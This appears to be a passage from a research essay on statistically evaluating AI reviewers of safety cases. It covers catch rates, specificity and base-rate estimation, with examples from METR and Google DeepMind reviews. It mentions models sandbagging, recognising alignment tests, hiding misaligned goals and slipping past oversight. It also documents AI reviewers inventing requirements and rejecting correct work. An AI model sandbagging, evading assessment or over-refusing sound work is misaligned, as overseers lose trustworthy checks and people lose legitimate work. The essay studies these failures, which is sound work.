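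None of these methods can detect a flaw that no available reviewer can recognise. Good–Turing estimation and capture–recapture both start from flaws that somebody found, and a held-out class contains flaws that somebody can describe. If Litvak's 100 errors had been natural, his systems would have found 93, and an estimate from those 93 could have reached 100 only if the other seven resembled the errors that only a few systems caught. An estimate of *u* from past reviews is therefore best treated as a minimum.

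### How far catalogues of defeaters help

A reviewer can look for missing material more easily with a list of what should be there. Fox and colleagues' AI judges detected more omissions when told to list the facts in the consultation and then check the note for each one. Using one version of this procedure, the judges flagged 37 per cent of the notes with omissions and 6 per cent of the intact ones. That is still a low catch rate, and the judges had a transcript to draw the list from. No transcript lists all the hazards of a new AI system, so the list has to come from experts, past accidents or other safety cases.

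Catalogues of defeaters, meaning reasons to doubt a safety claim, could supply part of it. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) classifies defeaters from publicly available cases, but it is meant only as an initial guide and leaves tests with users to later work. In *Defeater Cards* (2026), Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, largely the same team, proposed a standard way to record individual defeaters. They reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 criteria for good documentation. Each card records what the doubt is, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, and how to deal with it.

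One card is about a drone that combines several sensors to detect nearby aircraft. The safety case assumed that using several sensors made detection more reliable. The objection on the card is that combining badly calibrated sensors can amplify their errors. A reviewer could reuse that objection for another system with several sensors.

Gohar and colleagues have published twelve cards from seven systems, in addition to two worked examples. The cards are not meant to be exhaustive, and the team has not measured whether reviewers catch more flaws with them. They also found that many defeaters in the literature amount to "Unless it doesn't work," which is too general to be useful.

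The older *CoDefeater* experiment shows that an expert's list can be incomplete. Gohar and Lutz asked an expert to list defeaters for a claim that a drone's battery had enough charge for its mission, and the expert listed 20. They then repeatedly asked GPT-3.5 for more, and it produced five new ones that they judged feasible, including that birds might attack the drone and force it to keep dodging. The expert's list therefore contained at most 80 per cent of the defeaters (20 of 25).

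GPT-3.5, in turn, completely missed 17 of the 123 defeaters that people had written for the battery case and a larger case for the Large Hadron Collider. Many of these questioned an unstated assumption, such as whether a safety system was monitoring the right signal. A current model would probably miss fewer, but unstated assumptions are also hard to catalogue because they often concern a detail of one particular system.

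A catalogue can raise a reviewer's test score without reducing *u* if the tester uses the same catalogue to choose which flaws to plant. In *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026), automatic checks designed for particular classes of defect caught all 27 planted defects of those classes, while a general AI reviewer caught 11. The checks are clearly better at finding those defects, but their perfect score doesn't measure how well they find any other class. In a fairer test of a catalogue, a separate team that has not seen it would choose the flaws.

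A tester can measure a catalogue's coverage by collecting natural flaws that people found after it was finished and counting how many fit no entry. If 6 out of 40 fit none, the estimate of *u* is 15 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 6 to 30 per cent. Vague entries would make this count too low, because an entry such as "the evidence may be unreliable" fits almost any flaw. The tester should therefore count a flaw as covered only if the entry would have led a reviewer to look in the right place.

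## Testing the reviewer on sound arguments

A planted-flaw test contains no sound cases, so it cannot measure the specificity *s*, the share of sound cases that the reviewer accepts. To measure *s*, a tester mixes sound cases with flawed ones, makes the two kinds look alike, and asks the reviewer to accept or reject each case without saying how many are flawed. The catch rate should come from the same run with the same instructions, because a reviewer can easily raise either rate by letting the other fall.

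A rough estimate of the specificity is often good enough. If the reviewer accepts 18 of 20 sound cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the specificity is wide, from 68 to 99 per cent. But if the catch rate is 95 per cent and half of submissions are flawed, the chance that an accepted case is flawed varies only from 4.8 to 6.8 per cent across that interval. Precision matters more when the specificity is low. If the reviewer accepts only 4 of the 20, the interval runs from 6 to 44 per cent, and the chance that an accepted case is flawed could be from 10 to 47 per cent.

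### Catching the bugs and rejecting the correct code

Mahmud's test of AI models on chip-design code included a correct version of each of the 114 buggy modules. Eleven of the twelve models missed at most 3.5 per cent of the bugs, but individual models rejected from 2 to 59 per cent of the correct modules. Altogether, the models made 325 false rejections and missed 59 bugs. The table shows five of the models. Its last column is calculated from the counts, using equal numbers of buggy and correct modules.

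| Reviewer | Bugs missed (of 114) | Correct modules rejected (of 114) | Share of accepted modules with a bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 6 | 0.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4 | 2 | 3.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 33 | 4.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2 | 67 | 4.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30 | 47 | 31% |

Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.4 would have scored the same in a test with only buggy modules, but GPT-5.4 rejected 33 correct modules and Haiku rejected 2. GPT-4.1 missed fewer bugs than either, but the modules it accepted were no more reliable than Haiku's, because it accepted so few correct ones. The counts of missed bugs are small, so chance could explain the differences between these three models in the last column, though not the gap in false rejections.

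Mahmud found three recurring causes of false rejections. Some models misapplied the hardware language's rules, for instance by claiming a calculation would lose digits that the language keeps. Some invented requirements about timing, resets or coding conventions that were not in the specification. Others rejected constructs that a newer dialect of the language allows. Invented requirements are probably the biggest danger for safety cases, because "acceptably safe" is much less definite than a chip specification, and a reviewer can always ask for one more test. Longer designs with several parts led to the most rejections, which is a bad sign for safety cases that run to several hundred pages.

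The same tendency appears in ordinary software. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models correct and buggy solutions to more than 700 programming tasks, and the models often rejected the correct ones. They did so more often when asked to explain the verdict and propose a fix.

Jin and Chen's prompts asked for the verdict first, which may explain why that result seems to conflict with the usual advice to make a model reason. Mahmud's experiments suggest that the order matters. GPT-4.1 rejected 19 per cent of correct modules when it traced the logic before giving a verdict. It rejected 61 per cent when he told it to trace the logic after the verdict, and 59 per cent when it gave a verdict and then a short reason.

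However, reasoning first also made GPT-4.1 miss 10 bugs instead of 2, so the share of accepted modules with a bug rose from 4 to 10 per cent, even though overall accuracy rose from 70 to 86 per cent. GPT-4.1 mini changed in the same way, while Gemma 4 31B made fewer false rejections without missing more bugs. Anyone who corrects an over-strict reviewer therefore has to measure the catch rate again.

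Asking the same model repeatedly does not help. Mahmud took the majority verdict from five attempts by each of three models, and their accuracy did not improve, because the five verdicts were identical for 93 to 94 per cent of modules. A developer who resubmits a sound case that was rejected will probably see the same model reject it again. Comparing different models is more useful. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on 219 of the 228 modules and were right about 217 of those, leaving nine to settle by simulation. Safety cases on which models disagree could go to a reference review.

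### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A reviewer who rejects most cases will catch most flaws, sometimes by accident. Mahmud therefore checked the explanations for all 1,309 correct rejections of buggy modules. Two AI judges labelled each explanation, a third settled disagreements, and a person checked every explanation labelled false.

About 94 per cent of the explanations named the real defect. The judges marked 50 as citing a nonexistent defect, and the human check confirmed 48 of these. Another 23, all from Llama 3.3 70B, were too vague to identify a defect. That model rejected 74 per cent of the buggy modules but correctly explained only 41 per cent. In one module, the reset acted immediately, although the specification required it to wait for the clock. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected the module, but their explanations cited a legal construct and did not mention the reset.

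If a reviewer rejects a flawed case for the wrong reason, the rejection may last only until the developer resubmits it. The developer can show that the objection is mistaken or rewrite the passage criticized, and the real flaw will still be there. If only rejections for the right reason count, GPT-4.1's catch rate falls from 98 to 90 per cent, so its miss rate rises about fivefold. False objections can thus both lower a reviewer's specificity and inflate its catch rate.

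### False flags and false rejections

*Auditing AI peer reviewers*, by Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, planted 357 errors in scientific papers and used clean copies as a control. For most of the twelve reviewing systems, AI judges and automatic checks found that fewer than 10 per cent of the flags on clean copies were clearly false.

Claude Opus 4.7 caught nearly the same share of the planted errors in the astrophysics papers with a long, detailed prompt (53.3 per cent) as with a much shorter one (52.5 per cent). A clear difference between the prompts appeared only on the clean copies, where 5 per cent of its flags were false with the long prompt and 19 per cent with the short one.

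The share of objections that are false is still not the specificity, because one false but serious objection can make the reviewer reject a sound case. Suppose a reviewer raises ten objections to each of 20 sound cases. Of these 200 objections, 10 (5 per cent) are false and serious enough for a rejection, and the rest are correct but minor. The specificity is 50 per cent if the ten serious objections concern ten different cases, but 95 per cent if they all concern the same case. If a reviewer raises only one objection across all 20 cases and it is false, the share of false objections is 100 per cent, but the specificity is at least 95 per cent.

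A sound case is also less likely to be accepted when the reviewer raises more objections. If each objection has an independent 2 per cent chance of being false and serious, a sound case has an 82 per cent chance of acceptance with 10 objections and a 45 per cent chance with 40.

Skepthical, the reviewing system that Zubeldia and colleagues built, raised 106 flags on the 15 clean astrophysics papers, or about seven per paper. Only three of the flags were clearly false, so at least 12 of the papers had no clearly false flag. Still, an editor who rejected every flagged paper would probably have rejected nearly all of them, while one who ignored minor flags might have accepted most.

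The share of false flags also varies widely by kind of flag. Across the stronger systems combined, 30 per cent of the mathematical flags on astrophysics papers were false, as were 67 per cent of those on machine learning papers. For flags on general issues, the share was 3 per cent. If mathematical objections are more likely to lead to a rejection, the low overall share of false flags is misleading.

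False alarms are harder to score than catches because a clean document has no list of known errors to score against. When the AI judges decided whether a review had found a planted error, the correlation between their verdicts was at least 0.9. When they decided whether a general objection to a clean paper was false, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.6. A person checked the judges' decisions about planted errors for one paper, but nobody checked their decisions about false alarms.

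### Are invented objections harmless?

*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) describes a method in which a language model suggests defeaters for an assurance case and engineers decide what to do with them. Viger argues that an invented defeater creates false doubt instead of false confidence, and so leads to "over-cautiousness, not safety concerns".

This is reasonable for Viger's intended use, because the suggestions are questions for engineers, who can discard the bad ones. Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tried the method on two industrial cases, one nuclear and one automotive. The cases' developers confirmed 25 per cent of the 171 generated defeaters as reasonable doubts or errors. According to Viger, only about 5 per cent contained hallucinations beyond repair, such as complete irrelevance. That leaves roughly 70 per cent that were neither confirmed nor beyond repair.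 Engineers can ignore these, but a reviewer who treated each one as grounds for rejection would hardly ever accept a case.

The argument is weaker if the objections help decide whether a case is accepted. Viger is right that over-caution does not by itself let more flawed cases through, but it keeps sound ones out, so flawed cases make up a larger share of those accepted. If half of submissions are flawed and the reviewer catches 95 per cent of them, cutting the share of sound cases it accepts from 90 to 40 per cent raises the share of accepted cases that are flawed from 5 to 11 per cent. People may find a strict reviewer's acceptance especially reassuring even though it is less informative.

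These figures also assume that decision-makers always follow the reviewer's verdict. At the lower specificity, the reviewer rejects 775 of every 1,000 cases, and 300 of those are sound. Suppose decision-makers lose patience with so many rejections of sound cases and override one rejection in five at random. Another 95 flawed cases then get through, along with 60 sound ones. The number of accepted flawed cases rises from 25 to 120, and the share of accepted cases that are flawed rises from 11 to 32 per cent.

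There is good evidence that people learn to ignore frequent false alarms. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* attributes this "cry wolf" effect to low alarm thresholds. Designers set them low to avoid missing dangerous events, so most alarms are false, and operators trust the alarms less and respond more slowly or not at all. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of hospital alerts, of which 30 reported mainly negative effects. Staff sometimes ignored alarms that could have signalled real deterioration. Override rates for medication alerts can exceed 90 per cent, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*.

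Software teams report similar problems with AI reviewers. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), one developer recalled that the first versions of a code review bot were so noisy that people were going to ignore it. Some teams cut back on AI review because it was imprecise or poorly presented.

*Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites some simulator studies in which false alarms made drivers less likely to respond to collision warnings, and others in which the false-alarm rate made little difference. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* notes that a clinician may have a good reason to override an alert, such as a known exception. If the decision-makers in the example overrode half of the 300 false rejections but only 2 per cent of the 475 correct ones, the risk after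 acceptance would fall from 11 to about 9 per cent.

The outcome therefore depends on how well people can tell good objections from bad ones. Graydon and Lehman warn that supervising a language model is a different task from doing the analysis, and that nobody knows how well people supervise one. A company could find out by recording the reason for every override and sending a sample of those cases to a reference review.

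### Finding sound cases to test with

A tester can make a case flawed with a single edit, but showing that a case is sound means ruling out every fatal flaw. Simply assuming that unaltered cases are sound can badly distort the results. Suppose 20 of 100 supposedly sound cases contain a natural fatal flaw, and two reviewers assess them:

- **A careful reviewer** has a catch rate of 95 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent. This reviewer accepts 72 of the 80 sound cases and 1 of the 20 flawed ones, for an apparent specificity of 73 per cent.
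- **A lax reviewer** has a catch rate of 30 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent. This reviewer accepts 76 sound cases and 14 flawed ones, for an apparent specificity of 90 per cent.

The lax reviewer looks much better, mainly because the test counts the careful reviewer's correct rejections as mistakes. The tester can fix most of this problem by re-examining only the rejected cases, 27 for the careful reviewer and 10 for the lax one. If the tester drops the 19 cases that the careful reviewer rightly rejected, that reviewer has accepted 73 of the remaining 81, or 90 per cent. The same correction gives the lax reviewer 96 per cent. Both figures are close to the true acceptance rates for sound cases.

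Cases that several different reviewers reject deserve the closest look. All twelve models in Mahmud's test rejected one supposedly correct module, which had passed its simulation but did not match its specification. So 12 of the 325 apparent false rejections were correct.

Testers can get sound cases by using small arguments that a computer can check. For example, the main claim might be that a short program never opens a network connection, supported by a proof that a proof-checking program can verify. A tester could make hundreds of these cases and be nearly certain that they are sound. They are well suited to testing whether a reviewer invents faults in valid reasoning.

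But little of a frontier AI safety case takes this form. *Formal Assurance Arguments*, a NASA paper, notes that engineers can sometimes prove that code meets a formal specification, but that it is unclear whether formalising assurance arguments would improve them. No proof checker can confirm that a list of hazards is complete, or that stealth in humans is a good proxy for stealth in an AI system.

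Testing on small cases probably also makes the reviewer's specificity look too high. If a reviewer wrongly faults 1 per cent of short arguments, and these mistakes are independent, it would wrongly fault 63 per cent of sound cases that contain 100 such arguments. Poor results on small cases are therefore a strong warning, but good results are only weak evidence that the reviewer would do well on full safety cases.

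Real safety cases whose authors have fixed them after a reference review are much closer to what the reviewer will face. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report could be a starting point. Its authors could fix the flaws METR found, for instance by replacing the survey with the stronger evidence METR relied on. Another team would then need to confirm that no fatal flaw remained.

A case that passes the reference review may still contain flaws that the reference reviewers missed. If the tested reviewer misses the same flaws and accepts the case, the tester will count that decision as correct. Repaired cases may also be unusually easy to accept, because their authors have already answered the most likely objections. The measured specificity would then be higher than the reviewer's specificity on ordinary submissions.

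Repaired cases will also be scarce. Reference reviews are expensive, and Odu, Belle and Wang note in *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo* that complete assurance cases are usually very large and hard to obtain because of confidentiality. For frontier AI, if Westover is right that nobody knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, all of the available sound cases would be about weaker models. A tester could then measure how often a reviewer accepts a good argument that a model lacks the ability to do harm, but not how often the reviewer accepts a good argument that a dangerous model is under control.

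As a control, testers can pair each sound case of either kind with a copy that contains one fatal flaw. Because the two versions have the same subject, length and style, those features cannot explain why a reviewer accepts one and rejects the other. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-4.1 each caught more than 96 per cent of the bugs, but Claude Haiku 5.5 judged both versions correctly for 95 per cent of designs and GPT-4.1 for only 40 per cent.

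Given both versions side by side, GPT-4.1 picked the correct one in 62 per cent of pairs, whichever came first. Someone reviewing a real safety case has no second version to compare it with, so a test should present the two versions separately.

Matched pairs still need a sound original. If the original has a fatal flaw that nobody planted, a good reviewer will reject both versions, and the tester will wrongly record a false rejection. Making ten flawed versions of one sound case adds nothing to the estimate of specificity, because there is still only one sound case. A frontier AI tester might have only a handful of sound cases. Matched pairs can then show whether a reviewer responds to particular flaws in realistic documents, but the estimate of specificity will remain uncertain. If a reviewer accepts five sound cases out of five, the 95 per cent confidence interval for specificity runs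 from 48 to 100 per cent, which at least rules out a reviewer who rejects nearly everything.

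## Estimating how many submitted cases are flawed

The formula for the risk after acceptance also requires the base rate *f*, the share of submitted cases that are flawed. The share of cases that the reviewer rejects is not a reliable estimate of *f*. A reviewer who rejects 40 of 100 cases has probably rejected some sound ones and accepted some flawed ones, and the rejection rate equals *f* only if those two numbers happen to be the same.

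### Correcting the rejection rate

The reviewer rejects a share *r* of the flawed cases and a share 1 − *s* of the sound ones. As a share of all submissions, that makes:

share rejected = *fr* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *s*)

Collecting the terms that contain *f* turns the right-hand side into *f*(*r* + *s* − 1) + (1 − *s*). Solving for *f* then gives:

*f* = (share rejected + *s* − 1) / (*r* + *s* − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Suppose the reviewer rejects 40 per cent of submissions and has a catch rate of 95 per cent. The base rate is then 35 per cent if the specificity is 90 per cent, and 42 per cent if the specificity is 100 per cent. If the specificity is only 60 per cent, the base rate is zero, because the reviewer would reject 40 per cent of cases even if all of them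 were sound.

With a specificity of 50 per cent, the formula gives −22 per cent. A reviewer with those error rates would reject about half of the cases or more, whatever the developers submitted, so a rejection rate of 40 per cent means that chance has distorted the figures or that the error rates are wrong for these cases. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) recommends discarding such combinations of error rates. Some researchers replace a negative result with zero, but that can hide error rates that don't fit the cases.

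The formula fails for the reviewer who rejects 95 per cent of cases at random, because *r* + *s* = 1 and the denominator is zero. This reviewer's rejection rate is 95 per cent whatever the base rate. For a reviewer only slightly better than chance, the denominator is small, so small errors in the other numbers produce large errors in *f*.

Even a good test can leave the estimated rate very uncertain. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant people in an East African survey tested positive for HIV, or 5.3 per cent. An earlier study had checked the test on 221 infected people, of whom 208 tested positive, and 32 uninfected people, of whom 31 tested negative. Correcting for the test's errors gives an estimate of 2.4 per cent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from zero to about 10 per cent. Most of this uncertainty comes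 from the small number of uninfected people in the earlier study. One more false positive among them would have made the estimate negative, and one fewer would have raised it to 5.7 per cent.

Sound safety cases are similarly scarce, which limits the precision of the estimate. Suppose a reviewer caught 57 of 60 flawed test cases, accepted 18 of 20 sound ones, and rejected 40 of 100 real submissions. The estimated base rate of flawed submissions is 35 per cent, with a rough 95 per cent confidence interval from 20 to 51 per cent. If the reviewer had rejected 400 of 1,000 submissions, the interval would still run from 24 to 46 per cent, mainly because the specificity estimate would still rest on 20 cases.

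### Why an inflated catch rate does double damage

The correction assumes that the reviewer has the same error rates on real submissions as in the test. Researchers who use AI models as judges face the same problem. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes the Rogan–Gladen correction for their results, and *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies it to a model that decided whether pairs of review comments were similar. In that study, the correction depends on the assumption that the model's error rates, measured on 164 pairs, stayed constant across 65,704 pairs.

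For safety cases, *r* is the doubtful number because it is usually measured on planted flaws, and natural ones may be harder to catch. The table shows what a lower catch rate on real submissions would mean if the reviewer rejects 40 per cent of them and has a specificity of 90 per cent.

| Catch rate on real submissions | Base rate | Risk after acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 35% | 2.9% |
| 75% | 46% | 19% |
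| 60% | 60% | 40% |
| 50% | 75% | 63% |

For a given number of rejections, a lower catch rate means that more flawed cases were submitted and that a larger share of them were accepted. Someone who uses a catch rate of 95 per cent from a planted-flaw test when the true rate is 60 per cent will therefore underestimate both the base rate and the miss rate, and will put the risk at 3 per cent instead of 40. Errors in the specificity matter much less here. With *r* at 95 per cent and 40 per cent of cases rejected, the risk cannot exceed 3.5 per cent, whatever the specificity.

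### Two reviewers and two groups of cases

The Hui–Walter method, which two statisticians published in 1980, estimates the base rate and the error rates together, without a reference review or any planted flaws:

1. Choose two groups of cases with different base rates, such as cases from experienced and inexperienced teams.
2. Have two reviewers assess every case separately.
3. In each group, count the cases that both reject, that only the first rejects, that only the second rejects, and that both accept.
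4. Find the base rates, catch rates and specificities that best reproduce those counts.

The four shares in each group add up to 100 per cent, so each group gives three independent numbers and the two groups give six. There are also six unknowns: a catch rate and a specificity for each reviewer, and a base rate for each group. A single group would give only three numbers for five unknowns, so many different answers would fit.

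Each share gives one equation. If the reviewers' catch rates are *r*₁ and *r*₂ and their specificities are *s*₁ and *s*₂, for example, the equation for the cases that both reject is:

share that both reject = *f r*₁*r*₂ + (1 − *f*)(1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)

Multiplying the two reviewers' rates is correct only if they make their mistakes independently. *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies*, a study of tests for cattle, explains that independence means that once you know whether an animal is infected, one test's result should not change what you expect from the other. The method also requires each test to have the same error rates in both groups, which is doubtful for safety cases because experienced teams' remaining flaws are probably subtler.

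The assumption that reviewers err independently is the bigger problem when the reviewers are AIs. Suppose that 60 per cent of the cases in one group are flawed and 20 per cent in the other. In each group, 30 per cent of the flawed cases contain a flaw that neither reviewer can recognise. Each reviewer independently rejects 90 per cent of the cases with a recognisable flaw and 10 per cent of all the others. The method would then give base rates of 42 and 14 per cent and a catch rate of 90 per cent for each reviewer, but the true catch rate is 66 per cent. In the first group, a case accepted by a given reviewer would seem to have a 7 per cent chance of being flawed, when the true chance is 36 per cent.

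You could not detect the mistake from the counts, because the wrong estimate fits them exactly. The method cannot distinguish a sound case from one with a flaw that neither reviewer can recognise.

The veterinary study *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* does not assume that two antibody tests are independent, because both measure the same biological process. The same concern applies to two language models trained on much the same text. The study adds terms to its model to allow for dependence, but each term is another unknown. *Determination of the Diagnostic Performance of Laboratory Tests* compares two COVID-19 tests in three groups of people, which gives nine observed numbers and seven unknowns if the tests are independent. Adding two dependence terms raises the number of unknowns to nine, equal to the number of observed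 values.

Even a more independent pair, such as an AI model that reads the safety case and a team that tests the system, may have too few cases to assess. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* calculated that 50,000 samples would allow a planned trial of a cattle tuberculosis test to estimate a catch rate of 70 per cent to within about five percentage points. Flawed safety cases may well be more common than infected cattle, which would reduce the number needed, but nobody has thousands of frontier AI safety cases.

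### Examining a random sample

A more direct method is to draw some submissions at random and give each a reference review. If 12 of 30 are flawed, the estimated base rate is 40 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 23 to 59 per cent.

The ordinary reviewer's verdicts can improve this estimate. Suppose the reviewer rejected 15 of the 30 sampled cases, or 50 per cent, but only 40 per cent of all submissions. The sample then probably contains more than its share of flawed cases. PPI++, a method that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) compares with Rogan–Gladen, corrects for this:

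*f* = share flawed in the sample + λ × (share rejected overall − share rejected in the sample)

The multiplier λ depends on how closely the reviewer's verdicts match those of the reference review. With λ at 0.7, the estimate falls from 40 to 33 per cent. This approach doesn't use planted flaws, so it doesn't require the assumption that they are as easy to catch as natural ones.

But it requires a trustworthy reference review for every sampled case, and these reviews are expensive. The best public evidence on their cost comes from an outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case about scheming.

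### Four person-months for one case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming. Six people each worked on the review for about one day a week over three months, or roughly four person-months. This was enough for one round of comments, with little input from the company. At the same rate, reviewing 30 cases would take one person ten years.

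Each reviewer first read the case alone and noted concerns, so that the group would not settle on one view too early. The team then checked the scope and logic of the argument, modelled how the company might use the system, and worked out ways it could cause harm. They also weighed the evidence and wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case does not justify deployment.

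Some of the reviewers' objections were about what the case claimed. It did not define "severe harm", so they had to choose their own threshold, such as losses above $1 billion from a single incident. It also did not make clear whether the "internal deployment" it covered meant use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

Other objections challenged the premise that causing severe harm requires situational awareness and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. The reviewers looked for severe harm that had not required stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The Knight Capital loss falls short of the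 reviewers' own threshold, and both events were accidents, but the CrowdStrike failure shows that one change can get past ordinary oversight and do enormous damage.

The reviewers also found that the test results moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. Google DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms.

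This case looks flawed by the standards for a deployment decision, but Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. If it was only research, it was never a submission and does not belong in the base rate.

Their experience also suggests that a review could cost less if it stopped at the first fatal flaw. They found some gaps very early, and they write that, with closer contact, they could have rejected the case quickly and asked for the missing information. One fatal flaw is enough to classify a case as flawed, so mainly the cases that seem sound would need a full review.

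### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, but its verdicts are hard to sort into "sound" and "flawed". It grades its objections by severity. A "critical" issue is close to a fatal flaw, because it is likely to change the report's key conclusion.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning actions by a misaligned model that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR had three significant objections and nine minor ones. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 might reason towards bad ends in ways that Anthropic's tests would not reveal. METR still judged that the evidence and analysis supported the conclusion, so this case counts as sound.

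The verdict in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, from March 2026, is less clear, and a stricter reviewer might have called the case flawed. METR again agreed with the conclusion, this time for Claude Opus 4.6, and raised no critical issue. But it thought the model might have recognised some of the alignment tests as tests, and it found very little evidence limiting what the model could do. It was "Uncertain" about one of Anthropic's four key claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's assessment. METR also wrote that it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

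In May 2026, METR found that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was again mixed. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in its public text that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. Whether this case is flawed depends on whether its main claim is about the risk or the threshold.

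Few people can check that verdict. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the wider study behind the review, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### Why these reviews do not give a base rate

With the review of Google DeepMind's case, there are five verdicts. Only one case is clearly flawed, but four are if every doubtful case is counted as flawed. Even if the five were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of submitted cases that are flawed would run from about 1 to 72 per cent with one flawed case, and from 28 to 99 per cent with four.

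The five cases are not a random sample. Four come from one developer and one reviewer, and those four are not independent, since METR objected in both March and May to the weight Anthropic gave a small survey. The reviewers also had different aims. Barrett and colleagues set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, while METR asked whether it agreed with Anthropic's claims.

Publication is also selective. Barrett and colleagues call Google DeepMind's case unusually explicit about its structure and weaknesses, so cases that developers keep private, or never write down properly, could be worse. Developers may also influence which reviews appear. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic had the right to veto their review for METR. Anthropic didn't use that right or redact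 anything, but a veto could keep the most critical reviews from being published. The reviewers also describe their work as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report, so it would be a weak reference review anyway.

Older industries have a longer record of safety cases but no better estimate of how many are flawed. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) looked for fallacies in real safety arguments and used what they found to build the catalogue in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, which includes circular reasoning, unsupported assertions and the omission of key evidence. They aimed to help people avoid and detect fallacies, not to measure how common they are. A fallacy in a minor branch of an argument also need not invalidate the whole argument.

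*The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, describes an accepted safety case whose flaws were clearly fatal. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It had missed the key dangers, and BAE Systems, which wrote it, had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had approved the work without reading BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for more than 30 years.

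The Nimrod case shows that a mature industry can accept a worthless safety case, but Haddon-Cave examined it because the aircraft had crashed. Estimating the share of flawed cases from such inquiries would probably give too high a figure, because safety cases for systems that have had accidents are more likely to be flawed than submitted cases in general.

### Which submissions to count

The base rate also depends on when in the process someone counts. An earlier version of METR's October 2025 review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, compared with 3 and 9 in the final version. Anthropic had fixed some of the problems between versions, though METR had also added new ones to its list. In 2026, METR reviewed two versions of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected the public version to change to resemble the second (METR, 2026). A tester could count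 the two versions as one submission or two.

It is also unclear what counts as part of a submission. METR withdrew or downgraded some objections to the Opus 4.6 report after Anthropic privately sent it additional information. Someone who had only the report might have judged the case flawed when METR, which also had that information, did not.

Pooling first drafts with final submissions gives an estimated flaw rate that is wrong for both. Suppose 60 per cent of first drafts and 20 per cent of final submissions are flawed, and a tester pools equal numbers of each to get 40 per cent. With a catch rate of 95 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent, the pooled figure implies a 3.6 per cent chance that an accepted case is flawed. The actual chance is 7.7 per cent for first drafts and 1.4 per cent for final submissions.

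A decision-maker therefore needs the base rate of flawed cases at the stage where acceptance has consequences. For OpenAI's training runs, those would be the versions sent to the leaders who can veto the run.

AI-written cases need a separate base rate. A language model may make fewer arithmetic slips than a tired engineer but invent evidence or copy an argument that doesn't fit the system. If a developer uses one model and one template for 50 cases, the same unsupported inference could appear in all of them. A tester would then learn little more about the base rate from all 50 than from one. Switching to a new model could also change the rate suddenly.

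Earlier reviews also affect the base rate. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* includes a review by its own model, Claude. Fixing the flaws found in such a review lowers the base rate, but it also lowers the next reviewer's catch rate if that reviewer is Claude too. Authors may also learn what a reviewer looks for and change their submissions, so an estimate of the base rate needs to specify the date and population it applies to.

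## Allowing for authors who adapt and reviewers who notice the test

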